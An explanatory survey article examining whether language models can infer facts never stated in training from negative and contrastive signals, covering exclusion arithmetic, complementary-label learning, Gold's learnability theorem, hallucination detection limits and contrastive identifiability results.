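# Can a model infer what it never saw from negative and contrastive training signals, and how could we tell?

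## What would it mean for a model to infer something it never saw?

Large language models learn to produce text from very large collections of writing. Most of their training consists of examples to follow, but some of it provides only negative or comparative information, such as that a claim is false, an answer is wrong, or one text is better than another. People often work out facts from this kind of information. For example, a card player can deduce what an opponent holds by tracking which cards have been played. Whether a language model can do the same depends first on what "infer" and "never saw" mean for a system that outputs probabilities.

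### Next-word prediction, loss and finetuning

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. (Strictly, it works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model given "So long and thanks for" might assign 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To generate text, a program picks a word according to these probabilities, appends it and runs the model again on the longer text. Models answer questions the same way. After "Who wrote the book 'The Origin of Species'?" a good model gives "Charles" a high probability, and once "Charles" has been appended, it gives "Darwin" a high probability.

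Models learn these probabilities mainly in pretraining, a long first stage in which they repeatedly predict the next word in an enormous body of text. At each position, the training program computes a loss, a number that measures how poor the prediction was. The usual loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that came next. If that word was "all", at 0.44, the loss is 0.82; if it was "that", at 0.08, the loss is 2.53. The program then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, to lower the loss.

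As Jurafsky and Martin point out, this formula multiplies the term for every word except the true one by zero. The loss therefore holds no information about which alternatives were absurd and which were nearly right. Raising the probability of "all" still lowers the combined probability of the other words, because the probabilities must sum to one.

Finetuning continues training a pretrained model on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as legal documents or questions with good answers, often with the same loss. A later stage commonly uses preference data, in which people label one continuation of a text as accepted and another as rejected. A model's prior is the set of probabilities it assigns before the training under study begins, so a finetuned model's prior already includes what the model learned in pretraining.

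### A denial, a penalty and a contrast

A wrong answer can enter training in very different ways, as one school science question shows. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (Hamdan and Yuret, 2025) quotes the question from a standard test: which substance is a compound, sodium, chlorine, table salt or salt water? The right answer is table salt.

Suppose the training text contains the sentence "Salt water is not a compound." Next-word prediction handles this negated statement like any other sentence. The loss falls as the model gives more probability to "not" after "Salt water is", and to "compound" after "not a". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) states that pretraining attaches no true or false labels to statements and supplies only positive examples of fluent language. The sentence can therefore only affect the claim "Salt water is a compound" through what the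 model has learned about the word "not".

A trainer can instead pair the question with the answer "salt water", mark the pair as wrong and use a loss that falls as the probability of that answer falls. One such loss is −log(1 − p), where p is the probability of the unwanted output. Hamdan and Yuret mention unlikelihood training as a method that penalises outputs explicitly. The penalty conveys only that "salt water" is wrong. It does not mention table salt, and it does not rule out sodium or chlorine.

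With a contrastive signal, the loss depends on the difference between two or more examples. For instance, a trainer might reward the model for raising the probability of "table salt" relative to "salt water". Direct preference optimisation, a common finetuning method, trains on such pairs of preferred and rejected outputs. In the simplest version, only the ratio of the two probabilities counts. If "table salt" starts at 0.20 and "salt water" at 0.10, the ratio is 2. If they end at 0.04 and 0.01, the ratio is 4 and the loss has improved, even though the right answer has become less probable. The preferred output doesn't have to be correct either, so a trainer could rank "salt water" above "is playing the piano" and never show the right answer.

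Hamdan and Yuret also used wrong answers in another way. They finetuned one copy of a model to imitate wrong answers with the ordinary loss, then scored each candidate by subtracting that copy's log-probability from the log-probability under a copy without this training. The combined system picked correct answers far more often than before, even when the finetuning data held no correct answer. They doubt that a few hundred wrong answers could have taught the model the missing science, and credit the gain to knowledge already present in the pretrained model. The phrase "never saw" can therefore mislead, because an answer absent from finetuning may have appeared many times in the pretraining text.

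### Four levels of "never saw"

Even when we consider all of a model's training, "inferring something it never saw" can describe very different situations. The table grades them by what was missing from training, using the example claim "City 50337 is in France", where "City 50337" is a made-up label for a real city.

| Level | What training lacked | What it could still contain | How a model could reach the claim |
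|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The exact string | "France is the country where City 50337 lies" | By matching meaning across wordings |
| 2 | Every paraphrase | "City 50337 is the largest city in France" | By a deduction from one statement |
| 3 | Every statement that entails the claim on its own | Distances from City 50337 to many known cities | By combining many statements |
| 4 | Any evidence, single or combined, that fixes the answer | One distance, to one known city | By guessing |

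The absence of an exact string from the training data is a weak test of whether a model inferred it. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) lists passages that models still completed word for word after researchers had filtered them out of the training data. In one, the prompt ends with the dates "Friday, December 19 Saturday, December 20 Sunday," and the model continues the calendar correctly, which requires only a rule for counting days. Another is a numbered list of American presidents with their terms of office. Those dates follow no such rule, so the model presumably learned them from other texts that present them in different formats. Filtering out exact strings doesn't distinguish these two cases, although only the calendar looks like inference.

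*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes the design of a replication. The researchers gave a small open model, OLMo-2-1B, the first 25 tokens of documents from its training data and kept the documents for which it reproduced the next 25. Many were software licences and other boilerplate. They then sampled 1,000 memorised sequences and removed every verbatim copy from the data for a new training run. This removal establishes only level one, because a licence with one altered word stays in the data.

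If the training data contains no paraphrase of a fact, the model needs at least one step of deduction, or a rule that covers the new case, to infer it. For example, the sum of two long numbers may not appear there in any wording, but the rules of addition determine it. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) class arithmetic among "systematic" facts and find no statistical reason why pretraining should make a model hallucinate such facts.

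The city example comes from an experiment on hints spread over many documents. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) finetuned GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model, on distances and compass directions between known cities and five others labeled only with random numbers. The documents identified each city only in combination. One distance places the unknown city on a circle around a known one, a second usually narrows it to two points, and a third selects one of them. Because the researchers added noise to the distances, the documents, about 5,000 for each unknown city, narrow its location to a small area rather than a point. When asked to name the city with none of the distances in the prompt, the finetuned models were right 56% of the time on average. Drawing conclusions from training data that is not in the prompt is called out-of-context reasoning.

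An answer is identifiable when it is the only one that fits the evidence, but this always assumes a range of candidates. In another task from *Connecting the Dots*, models saw inputs between −99 and 98 with the corresponding outputs of a function whose name was a random string of letters, and they could often state its definition, such as x + 14. Infinitely many functions agree with x + 14 on those inputs and differ from it at 5,000, so the data identify the answer only for a learner that already favours simple formulas. Most inferences depend partly on a prior like this, so having one does not disqualify a conclusion, provided the evidence changed the answer.

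At level four no method of learning helps. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, call such cases arbitrary facts and model them as answers drawn at random for each question, independently of all the others. Their main example is birthdays. Imagine 365 worlds that differ only in the date on which one obscure person was born, with the same training text in all of them. The same training would produce the same model in every world, with the same probabilities over the dates. Those probabilities sum to at most one, so the model's chance of being right, averaged over the 365 worlds, cannot exceed 1 in 365. A larger model or more computation would not raise that limit, and even a correct answer would be a guess. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, to give the first author's birthday only if it was known, it gave three different dates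 in three attempts, all wrong.

The level depends on the evidence, not the topic. If the training text also contained 364 sentences, each ruling out a different date, the same birthday would be identifiable by elimination.

### Rival explanations of a correct answer

Suppose, then, that a model gives a correct answer which its finetuning data never stated. At least four explanations compete.

Recall means that the answer, or something close to it, was in the training data. A recent textbook, *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), contrasts replaying learned patterns with applying general rules to a new problem, and warns that memorisation "often disguises itself as reasoning." *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) grades chess positions from common ones, which a model could handle from memory, to wholly new ones. On positions with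 little precedent, base models (pretrained only) fell to the level of random play, and all the models proposed illegal moves far more often. Newer models did better, but progress was much slower on unfamiliar positions. Good moves in familiar positions therefore did not show that a model could apply the rules in unfamiliar ones.

A good prior can also produce the right answer without any help from the finetuning data. A model asked to define an unknown function may sometimes say "x + 14" whatever its finetuning. *Connecting the Dots* therefore measures how often the model gives each correct definition when asked about a different, randomly chosen function. With 19 functions, a model that always names one of them but ignores which one it was asked about scores 1 in 19, or about 5%. The paper considers this a harder comparison than the model without finetuning, which often refused to answer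 and so made the finetuned model look better than it was. Likewise, "Paris" is a likely reply to any request for a city's name, so a single "Paris" is weaker evidence than a consistent match between five labels and five cities.

A shortcut is a surface regularity that gives the right answer without the inference being tested. If the training documents had put City 50337 a few kilometres from Versailles, the model could have reached Paris through the association between the names Paris and Versailles, without combining distances. For this reason, the training data excluded all known cities within 2,000 kilometres of each hidden place. Noise added to the distances prevented exact matches with any that the model might have memorised in pretraining.

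The remaining explanation is that the model inferred the answer from its training documents, which together implied it.

All four explanations can produce the same answer. A correct answer favours one explanation over another to the extent that the first made it more probable. For an arbitrary birthday, a method that reliably works out the date makes the correct answer up to 365 times as probable as a blind guess does, so one success is strong evidence against guessing. But recall would also make the correct answer nearly certain, so the same success is almost no evidence that the model worked out the date rather than recalled it.

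Counting correct answers does not remove the difficulty, because the usual grading rewards guesses. Kalai and colleagues show that when a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for either an error or "I don't know", abstaining is never the best response, however unsure the model is. In 2025, OpenAI published figures for two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. Although o4-mini gave slightly more correct answers overall, it got about a quarter of the questions it attempted right, compared with nearly half for gpt-5-thinking-mini.

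*The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2025) notes that some researchers define an answer as memorised to the extent that leaving out particular training data changes it. This definition helps test whether a correct answer came from the model's prior, since an answer that survives the removal of all the evidence did not depend on that evidence. But it cannot separate recall from inference, because recall fails when the only document stating the answer is removed, and a valid deduction also fails when a document supplying a necessary premise is removed.

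The explanations may also apply together. *Reason to Rote* (2025) compared the components a model used to reproduce memorised noise from its training data with those it used to solve clean problems of the same kind. The components used for the clean problems appeared to be a subset of those used for the memorised noise, and the paper concluded that memorisation builds on mechanisms the model already uses to generalise. If that holds more widely, some correct answers will be partly recalled and partly worked out, and it would be useful to measure how much each process contributes.

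## How much can being told what is false reveal in principle?

An exclusion is the information that one candidate answer is wrong. How much it reveals depends on how many candidates there were, how likely each one was, and how the speaker chose which to rule out. We can calculate this with simple arithmetic when a question has a fixed list of answers. Other questions require a different theory, which began with work on how anyone could learn a language from correct sentences alone.

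### The information in one exclusion

In information theory, halving a list of equally likely answers yields one bit of information, and ruling out one of K answers yields log2(K/(K − 1)) bits. With ten answers, ruling out one yields about 0.15 bits, while learning the correct answer yields log2(10), or about 3.32 bits.

With ten possible answers, each new exclusion gives more information than the last because fewer answers remain. The second leaves eight answers out of nine (0.17 bits), the eighth leaves two out of three (0.58 bits), and the ninth leaves one out of two (1 bit). All nine add up to 3.32 bits, so nine different exclusions identify the answer as surely as stating it would.

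Elimination takes longer when exclusions repeat. Suppose a teacher draws each exclusion at random from the nine wrong answers, regardless of earlier draws. When m wrong answers are still unmentioned, the next draw is one of them with probability m/9, so the learner waits an average of 9/m draws for a new exclusion. Ruling out all nine therefore takes an average of 9 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/9), or about 25 draws. For an unknown birthday, with 364 wrong dates, the average is about 2,360 draws.

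In practice, candidates are rarely equally likely. Ruling out an answer that had probability q gives −log2(1 − q) bits. Suppose a model answering the school question about which substance is a compound gives "salt water" a probability of 0.60, "table salt" 0.30, and sodium and chlorine 0.05 each. Ruling out sodium gives 0.07 bits. Ruling out salt water gives 1.32 bits and, if the other answers keep their proportions, raises table salt to 0.75. Ruling out an error is therefore most informative when the model gives that error a high probability, although a training step that penalises "salt water" does not necessarily redistribute the freed probability in those proportions.

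### Learning classes from exclusions alone

Researchers in complementary-label learning have tested how much a classifier can learn from exclusions. Each training example, usually an image, is labeled with one class it does not belong to, and the classifier must learn to name the right class. *Learning from Complementary Labels* (Ishida, Niu and colleagues, 2017) introduced the problem and proved that it can be solved if the annotator is equally likely to choose any of the wrong classes.

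Ishida, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Complementary-Label Learning for Arbitrary Losses and Models*, give a short derivation of why this works. Let p(k|x) be the probability that image x belongs to class k, and let e(k|x) be the probability that the annotator names k as the excluded class. The annotator can only name k if the true class is a different one, which has probability 1 − p(k|x). In that case, k is one of K − 1 equally likely choices. Therefore:

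e(k|x) = (1 − p(k|x)) / (K − 1)

Rearranging gives the probability of the class itself:

p(k|x) = 1 − (K − 1) × e(k|x)

Suppose annotators see a clear picture of a 3 and name a digit it is not. They name each of the other nine digits one time in nine and never name 3, so the correct class is the only one they never rule out.

The same formula works for groups of people. Ishida and colleagues suggest using it for surveys on private matters, with respondents giving an answer that is not true of them. Suppose a question has ten options and 7% of respondents give option A as the untrue one. Then A is true of 37% of them (1 − 9 × 0.07), although no respondent has revealed a true answer. Because the formula multiplies the measured rate by K − 1, an error of one percentage point in that rate becomes an error of 9 points with ten options and 99 points with a hundred.

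An image normally has one exclusion, which leaves nine candidates. A classifier can still learn the correct digit because it tends to give similar images similar outputs. Across thousands of pictures of a 3, the exclusions cover all nine other digits, so a classifier that treats those pictures alike can fit the exclusions only by favouring 3. If the pictures were fully interchangeable, it would take about 25 on average, each with one random exclusion, to rule out every wrong digit.

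This pooling does not work for arbitrary facts. Ruling out one date for each of a million strangers still leaves 364 possible birthdays for each, because one person's birthday gives no information about another's.

Ishida and colleagues (2019) train a network on labels that each exclude one class. Their loss is the sum of the ordinary losses for all K classes, minus K − 1 times the loss for the excluded class. For an image of class y, each of the other classes is equally likely to be the excluded one, so on average the subtraction cancels the loss of every class except y, leaving the loss that the true label would have given.

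This cancellation holds only on average. With a finite set of images, the total loss can fall below zero, which an ordinary loss never does. The network then starts to fit whichever exclusion each image happened to receive. When Ishida and colleagues trained a simple linear model on MNIST, a standard dataset with 60,000 handwritten digits for training, the loss fell below zero after about 100 passes through the data. Accuracy on new digits peaked at about the same point and then declined. A more flexible network overfitted much faster.

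A poor result from negative examples can be due to the choice of loss, even when the examples contain enough information. In *Learning with Multiple Complementary Labels*, Feng, Kaneko and colleagues (2020) gave each image in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a random number of exclusions between one and nine. A network trained with the cancelling loss, based on the usual logarithm, reached 18.0% accuracy, where guessing gives 10%. The same type of network reached 75.4% with a loss that rewards a high total probability for the classes not excluded.

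### What exclusions cost in accuracy

Accuracy falls as the number of classes grows. In 2017, Ishida and colleagues trained linear models on 500 images of each digit, with each image labeled only with one digit it was not. The models were right about 95% of the time when they had to tell three digits apart, but only 56% to 59% of the time, depending on the loss, with all ten. The paper's proven upper limit on the error also rises with the number of classes, though it shrinks as the number of examples grows.

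The paper also compared true labels with exclusions. It used about K − 1 times as many exclusions as labels, on the grounds that one label corresponds to K − 1 exclusions. For three classes of simulated waveforms, the two did about equally well (85.3% with labels and 86.0% with exclusions). For ten classes of pen-written digits, 72 labels per class gave 61.7%, but 647 exclusions per class gave 41.1%.

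Counting bits helps explain the gap. With ten classes, nine exclusions equal a label if they all concern the same image. If they are spread over nine images, each rules out one class for its image and is worth 0.15 bits, so together they supply at most 1.37 bits, compared with 3.32 for a label. With three classes the shortfall is smaller, since two exclusions on different images supply at most 1.17 bits, compared with 1.58 for a label.

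Giving several exclusions per image improves accuracy, but most of the gain comes from the first few. Feng and colleagues varied the number on Kuzushiji-MNIST, a set of cursive Japanese characters in ten classes. With their logarithmic loss, one exclusion per image gave 77.1% accuracy, two gave 82.4%, four gave 87.6%, and eight, which leave only two candidates, gave 91.2%. A single exclusion leaves nine candidates, so reaching 77.1% with one per image shows how heavily the method relies on similarity between images.

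These networks were trained only on exclusions, and the 2019 paper by Ishida and colleagues shows how to choose the training settings without true labels too. The researchers used true labels only to measure the final accuracy. In that respect, the evidence is cleaner than most evidence from language models, whose pretraining data may have included the answer. But the method assumes the researchers know how the annotator picks exclusions.

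### Why the choice of exclusion matters

The Monty Hall puzzle shows that the choice of what to rule out can carry information. A prize is behind one of three doors, and a contestant picks door 1. The host, who knows where the prize is, must open an empty door other than door 1, and he opens door 3. If the prize is behind door 2, he had to open door 3. If it is behind door 1, he could have opened door 2 or door 3, and would have opened door 3 half the time. The prize is therefore twice as likely to be behind door 2 as door 1. If the host had instead picked at random from the two empty doors, even if one was door 1, and opened door 3, the prize would be equally likely to be behind door 1 or door 2.

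Annotators have habits of this kind. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Biased Complementary Labels*, give the example of someone who knows monkeys better than prairie dogs and so tends to label a meerkat "not a monkey". They describe such habits with a table of probabilities, one for each pair of true class and excluded class. Given that table, a network can learn to predict the exclusions from its estimates of the true classes.

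Biased exclusions can reveal far more than exclusions drawn evenly from the wrong classes. Suppose that each of ten classes has its own set of three exclusions, all equally likely, and that every class is excluded equally often overall. One exclusion then gives log2(10/3), or 1.74 bits, over eleven times as much information as an even one. At the extreme, if an annotator says "not a dog" for every cat and for nothing else, that exclusion identifies the class as exactly as the label "cat" would.

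Yu and colleagues compared exclusions spread evenly over the wrong classes with exclusions drawn from only a few classes for each true class (three when there were ten classes). The table shows the percentage of new images their networks classified correctly.

| Images | Classes | True labels | Even exclusions | Exclusions from a few classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 99.1 | 97.2 | 98.6 |
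| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 90.8 | 73.4 | 85.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 69.6 | Training failed | 62.8 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 63.3 | Not tested | 52.7 |

The network in these runs had the true probabilities behind the exclusions. Accuracy can fall sharply when those probabilities are wrong. The 2017 method of Ishida and colleagues, which assumes that each wrong class is equally likely to be excluded, scored 86.6% on MNIST when that was true and 29.1% when the exclusions came from only three classes per digit.

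A learner cannot work out an annotator's habits from exclusions alone. In their most realistic setting, Yu and colleagues therefore also gave the learner correct labels for 5 or 10 easy images in each class and estimated the habits from those. On CIFAR-10, this worked well when the exclusions came from a few classes (84.6% accuracy) but poorly when they were spread evenly across classes (43.0%).

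The way an annotator chooses which labels to exclude can also make classes impossible to tell apart, because each class needs its own pattern of exclusions. If an annotator excludes only "truck" and "ship" for cats and dogs, and does so at the same rates for both, no number of exclusions will separate cats from dogs.

Researchers can avoid part of the problem by controlling the questions. If a program picks a class at random and asks, for example, "Is this a cat?", the "no" answers are evenly spread over the wrong classes. *Learning with Complementary Labels Revisited* (Wang, Ishida and colleagues, 2024) lets the program ask about some classes more often than others. For each class, its method compares the images marked as not belonging to that class with all the unmarked images. The unmarked group contains both members of the class and non-members that happened not to receive that mark,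 and the method corrects for this using the share of images that belong to the class.

Learning from exclusions is still difficult when people choose them. Wang and colleagues tested their method on CIFAR-10 photographs, where crowdworkers had picked three classes to rule out for each photograph. Its best accuracy was 44.4%, and on a version with 20 classes it reached 20.1%, where guessing gives 5%. Several rival methods did no better than guessing. The workers sometimes ruled out the true class by mistake, and their choices followed none of the standard assumptions.

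More recent work uses AI models as annotators. *Embracing Biased Transition Matrices for Complementary-Label Learning with Many Classes* (2026) describes a data set in which LLaVA, a model that processes images and text, was asked to choose an incorrect label from four random candidates. On CIFAR-10, it mistakenly chose the true class about 0.24% of the time, far less often than people did. But its exclusions were spread less evenly, with an imbalance ratio of 3.26 against 1.56 for human annotators, even though the candidates were random. *CAVA* (2026) puts the practical limit of current methods at about 20 classes. The results of Yu and colleagues with 100 and 200 classes suggest that this limit depends on how much each exclusion reveals as well as on the number of classes.

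### Gold's theorem

A language model chooses among far more than 20 classes, and many questions have no fixed list of possible answers. A bridge collapse, for example, has an unlimited number of possible explanations, and ruling out one leaves all the others. An exclusion becomes informative again when the candidates are general rules, because one forbidden case eliminates every rule that allows it.

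E. Mark Gold analysed this situation in *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967). He treated a language as a set of strings, such as all the grammatical sentences of English. The learner knows a collection of possible languages, one of which is the target. It receives examples one at a time and guesses the target after each. It succeeds if all its guesses are correct from some point on, even if it doesn't know that it has reached that point.

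Gold compared two sources of examples. A "text" eventually lists every string in the language and no others, in any order and possibly with repeats. An "informant" goes through all possible strings and labels each one as inside or outside the language.

For example, take strings made only of the letter a. One possible language contains just "a", another contains "a" and "aa", a third contains "a", "aa" and "aaa", and so on. A final candidate contains every string of a's. Suppose the target is the third language, but the learner guesses the unlimited one. A text supplies only "a", "aa" and "aaa", which all fit the wrong guess, so no correct example will ever reveal that the learner has overgeneralised.

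Always guessing the smallest language that fits doesn't solve the problem. A learner that does this will be right whenever the target is finite, but if the target is the unlimited language, each longer string forces a new guess, and the learner never settles on one.

Every strategy fails. An opponent can repeat "a" until the learner guesses the language containing only "a", which it must eventually do if that language is a possible target. The opponent then supplies longer and longer strings until the learner guesses the unlimited language. It then repeats strings it has already shown until the learner guesses a finite language again. The opponent can continue this forever. Every string of a's eventually appears, so the examples form a valid text for the unlimited language, yet the learner keeps changing its guess.

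Gold proved that no learner can identify every language in a collection from positive examples alone if the collection contains all finite languages and at least one infinite one. The result applies to several standard families of formal grammar, including the context-free grammars that linguists use to model nested phrases.

The example becomes easy with an informant. Once the learner knows that "aaa" belongs to the language and "aaaa" does not, only the third language fits. The single negative example eliminates infinitely many candidates, including the unlimited language.

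In the general method, the learner puts the candidates in a fixed order and always guesses the first one that agrees with every label so far. Any wrong candidate ahead of the target differs from it on at least one string. The informant eventually labels that string, and the learner drops the candidate. After a finite number of drops, the learner guesses the target and never changes its guess again. This works for any collection of languages that can be put in a numbered list, provided that a procedure can check whether a given string belongs to a given language on the list.

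Positive examples are sometimes enough. In 1980, the computer scientist Dana Angluin showed that this requires every language in the collection to have a finite set of telltale strings. A language's telltale strings must not all belong to another language in the collection that is a proper subset of it. The unlimited language of a's has no such set, because any finite sample of its strings also fits one of the finite languages.

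### Generating true statements and detecting false ones

Language models only have to produce acceptable text, which Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan showed in *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) is much easier than identifying a grammar. In their version, an opponent picks an infinite language from a numbered list of candidates and presents its strings one by one, with no negative examples. After a finite number of steps, the learner must produce only new strings that belong to the language. They proved that one method succeeds for every such list.

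Suppose the target is either the set of all integers or the set of all integers from some unknown minimum upwards, such as −500. By the same argument as before, no learner can always identify the target from positive examples. But a learner can still produce a valid new number by adding one to the largest it has seen, whichever set is the target.

Their general method is similar. The learner looks for candidates that fit all the examples and lie entirely inside every earlier candidate on the list that also fits. It then produces a new string from the last such candidate it has found. Eventually the target qualifies, and any later candidate that qualifies lies inside it, so every new string from then on is valid.

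A learner that avoids invalid strings may miss many valid ones. For example, a learner that only counts upwards never produces most of the negative numbers, even when all of them are valid. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas proved in *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) that for many collections of languages, no learner can both avoid invalid strings and cover the full range of the language from positive examples alone. With negative examples as well, a learner can do both for any collection that can be put in a numbered list. Positive examples are therefore enough to produce some new truths, but often not enough to find the boundary between true and false.

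Detecting hallucinations requires that boundary. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025), Karbasi, Montasser and colleagues consider a detector that sees examples from an unknown set of correct statements and must decide, in the limit, whether a given language model ever produces anything outside that set. They proved that with correct examples only, detection is possible exactly when identification in Gold's sense is possible, so it fails for most collections of candidate sets of interest. With examples labelled correct or incorrect, detection is possible for every collection that can be put in a numbered list.

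To see why, suppose a model can output any integer. If the correct outputs are the integers from −500 up, the model hallucinates whenever it outputs a lower one. If every integer is correct, it never hallucinates. Any finite number of correct examples leaves open whether there is a minimum, but a single label marking −501 as incorrect shows that there is one. Karbasi and colleagues take their result as theoretical support for training with human feedback, which marks some outputs as bad.

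### From the theorems to trained networks

Gold's impossibility result concerns the worst case, in which an opponent can choose the target and the order of the examples. Real text is closer to a random sample, so the absence of a string can count as evidence. If the unlimited language would produce "aaaa" one time in 16, the chance that 100 random strings would not include it is about 1 in 600, so its absence from such a sample is strong evidence against the unlimited language. In 1969, James Horning proved that learners can identify certain probabilistic grammars from random positive examples alone.

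Absence from the training data is much stronger evidence about common patterns than about rare facts. If a construction never appears in billions of sentences, a model can reasonably treat it as ungrammatical. But the absence of a sentence about an obscure person's birthday is almost no evidence that the sentence is false, because most true sentences of that kind are missing too.

Ordinary text also contains denials. If a set of true statements included, for every claim, either the claim or its denial, a complete list of those statements would tell a learner which claims are false. Positive examples would then provide the same information as Gold's informant. But the learner would already have to understand "not", and the text would have to deny every falsehood. Real documents deny only a tiny fraction of the false claims someone could make, mostly those that people are inclined to believe.

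The positive results guarantee eventual success, but not within any set number of examples, and they allow unlimited computation. Gold's learner goes through a list of whole languages and tests each against all the evidence. Gradient training adjusts one set of weights in small steps, and these proofs don't guarantee that it will reach the same conclusion from the same examples.

A detector can also succeed without inferring anything. If it can check whether a model would ever produce a given statement, it can wait until one of the model's possible statements is labelled false, and report a hallucination from then on. This meets Karbasi and colleagues' requirement because every false statement is eventually labelled, but the detector cannot catch an error before someone labels it. A learner that concludes from "aaa" and "not aaaa" that "aaaaa" is also forbidden does go beyond its labels,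 but only because it was given the set of possible languages in advance.

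## Can contrast between examples reveal structure that nobody labelled?

Each exclusion in the complementary-label experiments named a class, as in "not a 3". Contrastive training can work without class names, and often the data shows only which examples belong together, such as two frames from one video or two crops of one photograph. (Preference training on pairs of answers is also contrastive, but someone has already judged which answer is better.) If a network learns about position, colour or truth from unlabelled pairs, it must do so from the comparisons and from assumptions about how the pairs arose.

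### The InfoNCE loss

An encoder is a network that turns an input, such as an image, into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Many contrastive methods scale each vector to length 1, so every image becomes a point on a sphere. The similarity of two images is then the dot product of their vectors, which is 1 if the vectors are identical, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

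InfoNCE, a widely used contrastive loss, takes one image, a related image and M unrelated images drawn at random. Let s⁺ be the first image's similarity to the related image, and s₁ to s_M its similarities to the unrelated ones. The loss is:

−log( exp(s⁺/τ) / [exp(s⁺/τ) + exp(s₁/τ) + … + exp(s_M/τ)] )

The exponentials make every term positive, and the constant τ, called the temperature, sets how strongly differences in similarity count. The fraction is the probability of picking the related image from M + 1 candidates, and its negative logarithm is the loss used in next-word prediction. Raising s⁺ lowers the loss, which pulls related images together. The other similarities appear only in the denominator, so lowering them also lowers the loss, which pushes unrelated images apart.

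For example, suppose τ = 0.5, the related image has similarity 0.9, and two unrelated images have similarities 0.1 and −0.3. The fraction is then 0.77 and the loss is 0.26. If the related image's similarity were only 0.1, the loss would be 0.90. The unrelated images also prevent a trivial solution in which the encoder maps every image to the same point and so matches all related pairs perfectly. With two unrelated images, that solution would give a loss of log 3, or 1.10, the same as assigning equal probability to all three candidates.

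### Recovering hidden factors up to a rotation

Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021) proved in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process* that, under certain conditions, an encoder trained with this loss recovers the hidden causes of its data. They treat each image as the output of an unknown process g applied to a list of latents z, which are hidden numbers such as an object's position and colour. The encoder f sees only the images.

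The proof assumes that the latents are spread evenly over a sphere. The latents z̃ of a related image must cluster around z with a probability density proportional to exp(κ z·z̃), where a larger κ means closer pairs. The process g must be injective, meaning that different latents always give different images. A plain white ball would violate this assumption, because turning it would leave the image unchanged, and no encoder could recover its rotation. The proof also assumes that the number of unrelated images grows without limit and that the encoder is flexible enough to reach the lowest possible loss.

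The first step of the proof shows that when M is very large, the loss is, apart from fixed terms, the cross-entropy between the true distribution of related pairs and the distribution that the encoder's similarities imply, so it is lowest when the two distributions match. This is because the sum over unrelated images, divided by M, approaches an average over all images. Since the latents are spread evenly, this average supplies the constant that turns the encoder's similarities into a probability distribution over the latents of the related image.

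In the second step, both distributions are exponentials of a dot product, so they can match only if the dot products agree up to a constant factor. The angle between the encodings of any two images on the encoder's sphere must therefore equal the angle between their latents on the hidden sphere.

The third step uses the geometric fact that a map from one sphere to another must be a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection and a change of scale, if it preserves every angle. Encoding an image therefore recovers its latents up to an unknown rotation or reflection A, so f(g(z)) = Az.

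A table of distances between cities has the same limitation. It fixes the shape of a map but not its orientation, because rotating or mirroring the map changes none of the distances. In the experiment with hidden cities, distances to known cities anchored the unknown ones, but the InfoNCE loss has no such anchors. The points (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have a dot product of 0.6, and a quarter turn moves them to (0, 1) and (−0.8, 0.6) without changing it. If the two numbers stood for size and brightness, the turn would swap their places and reverse one of them, with no effect on the loss. A turn of 45 degrees would mix them, so that neither number corresponded to size or brightness alone.

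Contrast can reveal how examples relate to one another without revealing what any direction means. Naming the directions then takes only a few labels. If there are ten latents, ten suitably varied images with known latents would be enough to work out A.

Zimmermann and colleagues also proved a stronger result for latents that fill a box, where each has its own upper and lower limit. If the distribution of related pairs uses certain measures of distance other than the ordinary straight-line one, training with a matching loss recovers every factor separately, except for order, sign and scale. The encoder would then separate an object's colour from the ground's colour, but its output still wouldn't indicate which was which.

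### When the assumptions fail

To test the theorem, Zimmermann and colleagues generated data by passing ten latents through a randomly chosen network. They measured how much of the variation in the true latents a linear formula could predict from the encoder's output (R²). When all the distributions matched the theory, the score was 99.4%, close to the 99.7% for an encoder trained on the true latents. Predicting from the raw data instead scored 67%. The encoder's score stayed above 98% in eleven other set-ups that broke assumptions about the distributions or the shape of the latent space.

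Recovery failed when the latents overall were bunched more tightly than related pairs were. Two random examples were then about as alike as two related ones, so the model had little contrast to learn from.

The researchers also rendered 250,000 images of a coloured object under a spotlight, with ten latents for position, rotation, colours and lighting. The table gives results for new images. The last column shows how well single encoder outputs correspond to single latents.

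| Encoder and pairs | Latents recovered up to a linear map (R², %) | Separate latents recovered (mean correlation, %) |
|---|---|---|
| Output in a box, as the theory requires | 96.7 | 98.3 |
| Output without limits | 96.4 | 54.9 |
| Output on a sphere | 65.7 | 42.4 |
| Output on a sphere, pairs made by altering images | 45.5 | 46.3 |

The encoder with unlimited output recovered nearly all the information but mixed the latents together, as expected from the argument about rotation. The bottom row is closest to ordinary practice, where trainers scale outputs to a sphere and make related pairs by altering one image, such as by cropping it. The theorem therefore explains how contrast can reveal latents, but it doesn't guarantee that a typical contrastive model has recovered them.

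The way pairs arise affects what a learner can infer, just as the way annotators choose exclusions does. On outlines of pedestrians in video frames 0.05 seconds apart, a loss that assumed mostly small changes with occasional large ones scored 77.1% at recovering the separate factors, compared with 58.3% for a loss that assumed normally distributed changes.

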